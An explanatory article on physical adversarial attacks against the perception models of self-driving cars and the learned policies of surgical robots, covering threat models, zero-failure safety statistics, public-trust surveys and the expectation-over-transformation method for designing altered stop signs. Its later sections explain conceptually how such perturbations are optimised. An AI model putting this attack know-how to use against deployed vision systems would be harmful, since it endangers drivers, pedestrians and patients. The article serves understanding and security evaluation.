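# Physical Adversarial Attacks and the Security of AI in Driving and Surgery

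## How learned systems take part in driving and surgery, and what an attack on them is

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, a surface or the light in a scene that makes a machine-learning system misread what its sensors record. Researchers first studied such errors in programs that sort photographs and emails, where a mistake does little harm. Cars now steer and brake using the output of similar programs, and engineers have begun to train networks that move surgical instruments, so an error can injure someone.

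Driving and surgical systems use two kinds of trained software. A perception model turns camera images or other sensor data into objects, distances or labels ("stop sign, 60 metres ahead"). A learned policy is a trained network that turns sensor data directly into the movements of a car or robot, without first producing a description of this kind. Whether an error in either one affects a person depends a good deal on the rest of the system.

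### One stop sign, from the lens to the brakes

As a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stop sign at a junction, a chip in its camera converts light from the sign into a grid of numbers. Many cars also have radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and some have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

The perception model takes in the grid and outputs a box around the sign, a label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold and passes the rest to a tracker, which links them from one frame to the next. A tracker usually needs several matching detections before it adds an object to its list, and it keeps the object there through a few missed detections. At 50 km/h, a camera that records 30 frames a second takes a picture about every 46 centimetres, so it captures the sign dozens of times before the car has to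 brake. A wrong label in a single frame therefore rarely matters, but one that persists for two seconds may well.

The planner then combines the tracked objects with the lane, the map and the traffic rules to compute a path and a speed, in this case a gentle stop over about 30 metres. A controller converts that into brake pressure, the car slows, and the camera records a slightly different scene. The planner relies only on the list for detected objects, so if the stop sign is missing from it and no stored map supplies the sign, the planner computes a speed for a junction without one, and the controller correctly carries out that speed.

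Engineers can also build the car around a single network, which takes the images and the current speed and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short path for the next few seconds. They train it on recordings of human driving, so it learns to slow down at stop signs without a written rule. This design avoids losing information between modules. But when the car fails to stop at a junction, there may be no list of detected objects for an engineer to inspect, and an attacker only has to change the car's movement, not the label of any object. In practice this design overlaps with the modular one, because developers often train such networks to output detected objects as well, partly so that engineers can check them.

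### How much the car does by itself

Driving automation is usually described using six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association, which run from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The 2021 revision kept these levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a human watches the road. A system at Level 3 or above performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 3 system may still call on a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human but drives only in certain places or conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. Emergency braking is not part of this classification, and manufacturers can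 fit it to a car of any level.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes and makes turns, but in November 2026 it still required a driver to monitor the road (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026), which makes it a Level 2 system. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers, and in Europe it now sells the software as Tesla Assisted Driving because Germany objected to the old name (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

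Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, works at Level 4. In September 2026 it opened rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data discussed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla's taxis in Austin also appeared to be running without supervision by August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted an international regulation requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News).

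A Tesla owner may catch a perception error in their car if they are paying attention, while the software in a Waymo taxi has to recover from one on its own.

### Navigation, remote handling and learned policies in surgery

Surgical navigation shows surgeons where an instrument is on a scan of the patient, a little like satellite navigation showing a car on a map. Staff scan the patient before the operation, then match the scan to the patient's body in the operating room, often by touching known landmarks with a tracked pointer. A camera follows markers on the instrument, and software calculates the position of its tip and draws it on the scan. Most of this is geometry and involves no learning, but a trained network might outline organs in the scan or recognise an instrument in the video. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists models that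 mark safe and dangerous zones for cutting during gallbladder removal. These displays don't move the instruments, so an error can reach the patient only through the surgeon's actions, and the surgeon has a chance to doubt it first.

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, carries out movements chosen by a surgeon, who sits at a console and works two hand controls. The robot's arms follow the surgeon's hands at a smaller scale, with the tremor filtered out. Hospitals had installed more than 11,000 of these systems by the end of 2025, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The latest model adds force feedback and far more computing power, but the surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments (Nordqvist, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*,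 2026).

Surgery has its own scale of autonomy, loosely modelled on the one for cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023. The paper placed 42 of them (86%) at Level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control. Four reached Level 2, where the robot carries out a preprogrammed action, and three reached Level 3, where it also draws up a plan for the particular patient. None reached Level 4 or 5. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines Level 4 as whole procedures with minimal human intervention and Level 5 as whole procedures with no human involvement.

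People disagree about how to apply these levels. The TSolution One, which mills bone for a joint implant while the surgeon supervises, is one of the Level 3 robots, but *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts robotic bone milling at Level 4 and the heart pacemaker effectively at Level 5. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) says no surgical robot has reached the top level. *Surgery 4.0* also notes that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned, which matters more here than the dispute over levels. A mill that follows a fixed plan has no trained network in its cutting loop that an altered image could mislead. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, though manufacturers advertised such features on three more.

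Learned policies are still experimental. They take the camera image and the position of the robot's arm, and output the next movement. Nordqvist recounts that in 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their system, SRT-H, had completed a sequence of 17 gallbladder-removal tasks on all eight organs tested, which were outside the body. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a policy in live animals. They trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, then gave it control of two robot arms in four other rabbits. It completed the operation in three, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a safety limit in the arm's controller stopped the attempt before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand.

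In those trials, the surgeon still placed the instruments, told the policy by keypress which phase of the operation came next, and could take over at any moment. The electric cutting current would flow only if five conditions held, including a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and an interlock under the operator's control. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and the trials did not resemble routine care.

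### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from faults and chance, while security concerns harm that someone causes on purpose. The two overlap because an attack that works also injures people. But they require different evidence, as the example of the stop sign at the junction shows.

Suppose first that twenty years of sun have faded the sign. An engineer can estimate how often cars will miss it by photographing a few thousand faded signs, running the perception model on the photographs and counting the errors. If the model misses the sign on one approach in 1,000 and a fleet makes 10,000 such approaches a day, the fleet will miss it about ten times a day. More photographs give a tighter estimate. The engineer is estimating Pr[f(x) ≠ y], where f is the model, x is an image drawn from the conditions that cars actually meet, and y is the correct label.

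Now suppose that somebody has altered the sign on purpose. Counting errors over 1,000 random stickers would hardly help, because the attacker tried designs until one worked, chose the junction where a miss would do most harm, and can use the same design against every car that runs the same software. The engineer also cannot estimate the risk from a natural frequency of altered signs, because the number depends on who wants to alter them and could change within a week. The engineer needs to know whether any change the attacker could make would cause the model to fail, and finding out requires either searching hard for such a change or proving that none exists.

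This is also why a good driving record is strong evidence that a car can handle faded signs but weak evidence that it can handle deliberately altered ones. In the 1.5 million rides Waymo gave in a month, its cars must have passed a great many faded signs, but perhaps hardly anyone tried to fool them with an altered one.

Ordinary safety evidence can also mislead if it is of the wrong kind. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy in a simulator before testing on animals. Across one series of five versions, the error in predicting a surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But when the policies ran the simulated arms, the share of trials in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. This second measurement is a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions change what it senses next. In the rabbit trials, the surgeon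 had to name each phase by hand because the model built for that job agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The new endoscope was enough to cause this, without any tampering.

### The definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Jin and colleagues give the usual formula:

f(x + δ) ≠ y

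Here x is the original image, y is the correct label ("stop sign"), and δ is the change, a grid of numbers added to the image point by point. The formula describes an attack only if the model labels the original correctly, so that f(x) = y, and the change leaves the correct label the same. A model that misses a sign painted entirely grey, for example, does not count as fooled. Researchers often enforce the second condition by capping the size of δ so that a person would notice little or nothing. Fading in the sun also changes the image and may produce a wrong label, so the definition includes the words "on purpose" to exclude it.

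In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can find such inputs by following a model's gradient in the direction that increases its errors. Engineers follow the gradient in the opposite direction during training to reduce those errors. In a paper posted in late 2013 and presented in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks fail in this way under changes that people can barely see.

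The images that Jin and colleagues feed to their surgical policies measure 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. Changing each number slightly in the harmful direction can add up to a large shift in the output, which helps explain why such small changes can be effective. A policy outputs a movement rather than a label, so the researchers measure how far that movement is from the one the policy would have made on the clean image. The attacker can add δ to the numbers after the camera has recorded them, which is a digital attack, or produce it beforehand with paint or light, which is a physical attack.

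### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. Without one, a report that an attack "worked" is hard to interpret. In Jin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants either to interrupt a surgical task or to push the robot's arm in a chosen direction. The attacker can alter the camera image, but not the reading of the arm's position, the commands to the robot or the controller. The attacker also has access to the policy's internal parameters and, depending on the method, its training data or the current image.

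This is a white-box attack because the attacker has access to the internal parameters, and so can calculate the gradient directly instead of guessing. Few criminals will have such access to a hospital's robot, but the assumption is useful in testing because it comes closer to the worst case than a blind search does.

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the network's parameters. For example, an attacker might buy a car, drive it past altered signs and note which ones the dashboard display shows. Each test requires a drive, and the carmaker may change the software before testing is finished.

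An attacker who does not know which model a car uses can try a transfer attack. The attacker downloads a public sign detector, uses white-box access to it to design an altered sign, and puts the sign up where the car will pass. This can work because models trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. It can also fail completely, and the attacker may not know whether it works until a car approaches the sign.

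How much an outsider can know about a system depends partly on what researchers publish. Jin and colleagues warn that openly releasing surgical data and policy weights may help attackers. Yee and colleagues have released the recordings from both their cadaver and live-animal sessions so that others can build on them. An attacker or an independent tester could use these recordings to train a substitute policy and practise attacks on it.

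## Arguments and surveys on whether to trust these systems

People who disagree about whether to trust driverless cars and surgical robots often accept the same facts. They differ over what to compare the machines with, who should bear the risk of the machines' mistakes, and how much a clean safety record proves.

### The case for trust

Supporters first argue that people do these jobs badly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated that American road crashes cause roughly 32,000 deaths and more than two million injuries a year, and attributed more than 90% of crashes to human error. Automated cars don't drink, text or fall asleep. Supporters also argue that because passengers have to travel somehow, a machine only has to be safer than the human driver it replaces. Once it is, they say, people die in avoidable crashes during every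 month of delay, so regulators should allow it on the roads as soon as it meets that standard.

The number of deaths caused by a delay depends on how quickly automated cars would spread. If they had 10% fewer fatal crashes than people and did all the driving in the United States, a year's delay would lead to about 3,200 more deaths. If they did 1% of the driving, the figure would be 32. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the bolder argument that cars deployed before they match human drivers may improve faster on the road, and so save more lives overall. It also warns that public reaction to an early crash might stop the industry.

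Without a surgical robot, some patients may get no operation at all. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* estimates that the world falls about 143.1 million operations short each year, and ranks surgical complications as the third most common cause of death. A robot slightly worse than a good surgeon could still help a patient who cannot reach one. But the first buyers of an expensive robot will probably be hospitals that already have surgeons, and the same article raises the concern that research and industry are concentrated in rich countries.

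Critics ask which human drivers automated cars should be compared with. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, though these groups overlap and a factor can be present without causing the crash. Because the average death rate includes impaired and distracted driving, a car slightly safer than average could still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver, who would then be worse off riding in it. The average is a fair comparison for pedestrians, because the drivers who pass them include drunk ones. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 refers to a competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average.

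### The case against, and the replies

A perception model's failures are hard to explain. When a person runs a stop sign, an investigator can ask why, and may learn that the sun was in the driver's eyes. A recording of a model's output shows that it missed the sign but not why, so engineers can't easily tell which other signs it would miss. Supporters reply that people also explain their own mistakes poorly, and that an engineer can run the car's recording through the software a thousand times, which nobody can do with a driver. Rerunning recordings helps engineers repair known failures, but it is less useful for failures that nobody has seen yet.

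Failures may also strike a whole fleet at once. If 10,000 drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake on any given day, and their mistakes are independent, about one happens each day. If 10,000 cars have the same average risk but share a software fault that makes them all fail together, they run for about 27 years on average without a failure, and then all fail on the same day. The expected number of failures is the same, but hospitals could cope only with the first case, and five quiet years in the second would make the cars look perfectly safe. Real faults would rarely be so extreme, though a bad update could bring a fleet closer to the second case. Supporters answer that engineers can correct every car after one failure, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time.

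Self-driving cars also raise a problem of consent, because a cyclist can't refuse to share the road with them the way a patient can refuse a surgical robot. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that three in four thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were no less likely to want this than those who hadn't. Supporters of self-driving cars can point out that nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk drivers either, and that societies manage that risk with licences, insurance and courts.

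However, those arrangements need someone to hold responsible. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. *Evolving surgical teams* raises a similar problem in the operating room, where a model's decision may leave staff unsure who is in charge.

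The last objection is that attackers can deliberately search for failures. Kalra and Paddock listed crashes caused by cyberattacks among the new risks that automated cars might bring. A common reply is that anyone can already sabotage a road by stealing a stop sign, and hardly anyone does. But a human driver may still slow down at a junction with no sign. The thief also has to steal a new sign for each junction, while an attacker who finds a weakness in a model can use it against any car that runs that model.

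### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a long clean run unlikely, so the run rules out high values. To find the 95% upper limit, set the chance of the clean run to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

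When n is large, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the upper limit is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than 1%, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles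 without a reported injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if no one dies during the test, and a real fleet will eventually kill someone. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it falls below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by 100 cars. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

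Commercial fleets have since made the miles easier to collect. Assuming an average ride of 5 miles, Waymo's 1.5 million rides a month in California would add up to 275 million miles in about three years. But these rides expose passengers and pedestrians to risk before much of the evidence is available. FIA accepts this to some extent, since it expects experience on the road to be the true test of automated driving and wants regulators to adapt the rules as evidence accumulates. Comparing the crash rates of these fleets with those of human drivers also involves differences in roads, weather and reporting that the formula leaves out.

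The formula requires 2,995 operations in a row without an injury to show that a surgical robot injures no more than 1 patient in 1,000, or about 4,700 operations if one patient is injured along the way. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need 15 years to reach 2,995, while 100 hospitals doing 30 each could reach it in one year. Trials of learned policies have been much smaller. SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins system, completed its gallbladder tasks on all eight organs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. Yee and colleagues' policy completed the operation in all three rabbits in which it took control, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. (With so few trials the exact formula is necessary, because 3/n would give 100% for the rabbits.) These trials were good evidence that the systems can do the task, but they were far too few to show how often the systems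 would injure someone.

The formula also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation but describes it as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". An attacker violates this assumption by changing the way the system is used. A software update changes the system itself, so miles from the old version count fully only if the update leaves the failure rate unchanged, which takes separate evidence to show.

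### An attacker chooses the input

Suppose a perception model misreads a stop sign when it bears one particular arrangement of marks, and wear and weather produce that arrangement in one camera frame out of 10¹². At 30 frames a second, a single camera would have to record for more than 1,000 years to see it once. A failure this rare would have almost no effect on a safety record. Even when it happened, the car's tracker would probably ignore it, because the model would read the frames before and after correctly. But someone who finds the arrangement with a computer can put it on a sign right away. Approaching cars could then record it in frame after frame, and the tracker would no longer filter out the error.

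The effect on the overall failure rate is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of frames that the attacker controls and s the share of those in which the attack works. The overall rate is then

(1 − a)p + as

If the failure rate without attacks (p) is 10⁻¹² per frame, an attacker who controls one frame in a million (a) and succeeds half the time (s) raises the overall rate to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500,000 times as high. Miles of clean driving put an upper bound on p, but they provide very little evidence about s if nobody was attacking the cars. Past values of a may not last, because a depends on what people decide to do.

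Road tests and clinical trials mostly estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. This average-case evidence is enough for the previous section's faded stop sign, but the deliberately altered sign requires worst-case evidence, about the most harmful input an attacker can produce. In that section's notation, the evidence must show that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ the attacker can make. A single failure disproves the claim, and random testing is very unlikely to cover every possibility. The surgical policies that Jin and colleagues attacked take in about 150,000 numbers per image. If an attacker can leave each number alone or move it one step up or down, the number of possible changes to one image has more than 71,000 digits. Nearly all of these changes may be harmless, and a trillion random tests could easily miss the rest.

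Developers can hire skilled testers to attack the system, which is much better than random testing. If 300 independent attempts fail, the zero-failure bound puts the upper limit on the success rate at 1%, but only for attempts like those. It doesn't cover a method that somebody invents next year, or an attacker with ten times the budget. Supporters of automation are right that attacks may be very rare, and if they stay rare, a weakness to them might cause few deaths compared with ordinary crashes. But attacks can quickly become more common once somebody publishes a method that works, while the clean miles in the record stay the same.

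### Surveys of drivers and passengers

In a survey by Batur and Pendyala, 24.7% of respondents said they would feel "somewhat comfortable" or "very comfortable" on a five-point scale about "riding alone" in an automated vehicle. About as many (22.0%) felt comfortable walking or cycling near one, and only 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing a ride with strangers. Comfort differed most between people who had ridden in an automated vehicle and those who had not. Only 7% of respondents had done so, and nearly 72% of them would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the rest. People who were already comfortable were presumably more likely to try a ride, so the difference may not mean that riding changed their minds.

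The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) includes a 2025 survey of 1,992 licensed drivers. All of them had watched a video about the levels of automation and said they understood at least some of it. When asked to rate possible concerns about full automation, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned that the technology might malfunction and 68.1% that someone might hack the vehicle. For Level 2 systems, the figures were 47.2% and 36.0%. The questionnaire described hacking as "accessing car computer network and disabling features". Altering a road sign doesn't require that access, so the 68.1% figure doesn't measure concern about physical attacks.

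The same survey asked how much drivers would trust each level "in avoiding a crash". Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated cars, taxis and buses also fell, but comfort with fully automated trains rose. Among the 316 drivers who answered in both 2019–20 and 2024–25, more than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cautions that this group may not represent the country. It suggests that news coverage of crashes and reckless driving by robotaxis may have shaped opinion, though its survey didn't test this.

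A separate survey by AAA, the motoring organisation that established the foundation, found a slight shift in the opposite direction. It interviewed more than 1,000 American drivers in January 2025, and 61% were nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). In AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The two surveys may both be right, because a one-year fall can occur within a longer rise, and being nervous about a ride differs from doubting that a car can avoid a crash.

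The British are warier still. YouGov polled 1,000 adults in Great Britain on 14 October 2025, and 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi in any situation. If cost and convenience were equal, 85% would take a taxi with a human driver and 6% a driverless one. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy, at 73%. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were also uncomfortable, though they tended to believe that driverless cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. People who hold both views may be objecting to today's cars, or to something other than the danger.

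### Surveys of patients and surgeons

Patients' willingness to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot depends heavily on what the robot would control. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation with such a robot. The share fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments, and to 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave the patient disabled. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but would not want a fully autonomous robot to operate on her while she was under anaesthetic. Another feared that a computer glitch would come too late for the surgeon to correct. The percentages are rough because fewer than one in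 ten of the patients contacted took part, but the interviews give a better account of patients' reasons than a poll can.

For *The OR black box in urology*, Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues (2026) asked patients awaiting urological operations at a hospital in Kiel, Germany, how confident they felt about AI-assisted surgery. Of the 300 who answered, 55.2% were confident about its use for the full procedure and 63.5% about its use for simple steps. Older patients were more confident, whereas the drivers who preferred Levels 4 and 5 in the American driving survey tended to be young. The question was ambiguous, since "AI-assisted" could mean a display that labels organs or a robot that cuts. The surgeon responsible for the patient also handed out the questionnaire, which may have discouraged doubtful answers.

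Wording matters just as much in *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees* (2026), a survey of 117 patients at an Irish hospital. It found that 85.5% would not swap their surgeon for one who used a robot. That doesn't necessarily mean they reject robots, since a patient who likes both robots and their own surgeon would give the same answer. A clearer result is that 87.2% wanted to know beforehand if a robot would take part. In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that 1,221 Americans liked fully autonomous surgery less than surgery with more human control, but they collected the answers in October 2020, so the results may not reflect current views.

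Surgeons seem fairly hopeful about AI but less sure about using it during an operation. In *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), on bowel surgery, 66.4% of respondents saw a role for current AI in surgery and 86.9% expected one in future. They expected more benefit from help with paperwork and scans than from advice during operations. Most saw distrust among surgeons as a barrier (72.1%) and worried about liability if a patient came to harm (76.2%). *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery* (2025) surveyed surgeons, trainees and medical students in Ireland, and 38.7% chose the accuracy and reliability of AI predictions as the biggest risk. Because 72.3% of those surveyed had no training in or exposure to surgical AI, the answers probably reflect general caution more than experience of particular systems.

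### Stated trust, use and warranted trust

A rise in driverless taxi rides is weak evidence of a rise in trust, because price, waiting times and curiosity also affect whether people ride. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. Most doubted the safety of driverless taxis, and only 5% had recently used one. Yet Waymo's rides in California reached a record in September. A small group of frequent customers can fill a fleet while most residents stay away. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it.

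Opinions and ride numbers don't measure whether a system deserves trust. In *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (2025), 61.3% of participants felt reassured by having a robot in surgery before a live demonstration, and 81.9% did afterward. A demonstration can correct false ideas about what a robot does, such as the belief that it works without a surgeon. But it is only one trial of the robot's reliability, and by the zero-failure formula, one success only puts an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate.

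Misplaced trust matters most where a person has to supervise the machine. The FIA warns that confusion about driver assistance leads some drivers to distrust the systems and switch them off, which loses the safety benefit, and leads others to trust them too much and stop watching the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that trust in Level 2 systems is growing, which could reduce or increase crashes depending on whether drivers who trust the systems keep paying attention.

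## How physical attacks differ from digital ones

A digital attacker edits the recorded image, so the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. A physical attacker has to alter a sign, or the light falling on it, which a camera then records from some distance and angle, in whatever weather there is. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers argued about whether an alteration could remain effective enough under these conditions to endanger a moving car.

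### A single image and a whole approach

Digital attackers usually work on a single image. In the earlier notation, they look for a change δ that makes the label wrong but stays small:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm of δ, written ‖δ‖, measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. A common norm is the largest change to any one number in the image. Image files usually store colours as numbers from 0 to 255, so with ε = 16 the attacker can shift every number by up to about 6% of the range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept within that limit in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

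The limit makes attacks easy to compare, since two laboratories can use the same images and the same ε. But it poorly describes the choices open to someone altering a real stop sign. That person can't change the trees and sky behind the sign, as a digital attacker can, and gains nothing from a change too faint for the camera to pick up. They can, however, cover part of the sign in any colour, because drivers are used to graffiti. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critique of how the field chose its problems, describes one well-known set of altered stop signs as "far from subtle". Those signs fit the usual rules only if the norm counts how many pixels change and ignores how much each one changes.

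The physical attacker's problem is closer to this:

f(t(x + Mδ)) ≠ y, for most viewing conditions t

Here x is the surface of the sign, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the attacker can make changes and 0 everywhere else. The function t turns the surface into the image a camera would record for a given distance, angle and lighting. δ has no fixed cap, though someone may replace the sign if the changes are too conspicuous. The condition requires "most" views because a car combines many frames, and the number the attacker has to disrupt depends on the car's tracker.

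### What a camera records of a sticker

At a distance d, a camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a width of 2d × tan 30°, or about 1.15d. At 50 metres, that is about 58 metres. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each metre spans about 33 pixels, so an American stop sign, which is roughly 75 centimetres wide, spans about 25.

| Distance | Sign (75 cm) | Sticker (10 cm) | Stripe (1 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
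| 50 m | 25 pixels | 3 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 6 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 125 pixels | 17 pixels | 1.7 pixels |

Each pixel records the average light from the patch of the scene that it covers. At 50 metres the patch is 3 centimetres wide, so black and white stripes a centimetre wide come out as a fairly even grey. Detectors often work on a smaller copy of the image to save time, which makes matters worse for the attacker. On a copy 448 pixels wide, the sign at 50 metres is about 6 pixels across and the sticker less than one. (The detector may well miss an ordinary sign at that size too.)

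From a distance, a camera can pick up only coarse, bold shapes, and people can see those too. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of ten years of research on physical attacks, notes that traffic signs are so plain that large changes to them are very noticeable.

The pattern also has to keep working as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, a car takes about three seconds to go from 50 metres away from the sign to 10. In that time the sign becomes five times as wide in the image, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records it about 86 times. The early frames matter most because the gentle 30-metre stop described earlier has to begin when the sign is only about 42 pixels wide. A pattern that works only at close range would take effect after the car should have started braking.

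### Designing for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced what became a widely used way to design changes that survive different views. They called it expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses δ to minimise an average:

E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), target)]

The target is the output the attacker wants, such as "speed limit". The loss L is a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the target. E_t means the average over randomly chosen viewing conditions t.

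A computer simulates a batch of views of the current design, some farther away, some tilted, some darker. It runs the model on each view and calculates how a small change to the design would affect the loss. It then averages these results, adjusts the design slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeats the process with a new batch. The calculation is manageable because each pixel in a simulated view is roughly a weighted mixture of points on the original surface plus a constant, so the computer can trace an effect on the image back to the surface.

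A made-up example shows why expectation over transformation favours coarse patterns. Suppose a fine pattern cuts the model's stop-sign score from 0.9 to 0.05 at 10 metres but leaves it at 0.9 at 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, for an average of 0.73. A coarse pattern cuts the score to 0.2 at all five distances, so its average is 0.2. An attacker who optimised only for the 10-metre image would choose the fine pattern, while one who used expectation over transformation would choose the coarse one because its average is lower. If the detector discards anything that scores below 0.25, the coarse pattern hides the sign at all five distances, and the fine pattern hides it only at 10 metres.

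Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change, and that if the range is too wide, no design may work at all. The method also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work from views outside the range. Even within the range, an attack that works well on average can fail from some views, which matters if it fails at the distance where the car decides to brake.

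Printing adds further errors, since a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen and may print the same colour differently from day to day. Athalye and colleagues simulated random colour errors along with changes in distance and light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, instead penalised designs that used colours a printer would get wrong. They combined simulated views with photographs of real signs because they suspected that simulation would miss some physical effects. They also used a mask to confine the changes to parts of the sign, in shapes that resembled graffiti.

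### The argument over moving cars

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks that made no allowance for physical conditions. They altered ordinary photographs, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone in normal indoor light and ran the results through Inception v3, a network that labels images. At ε = 16, their simplest method caused the network to mislabel about two thirds of the photographed prints, compared with a fifth of the unaltered ones. The most effective method on image files, which cut the network's accuracy to 1%, was the least effective after printing and photography, when accuracy recovered to 60%. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the method's subtler changes, which the camera was more likely to destroy.

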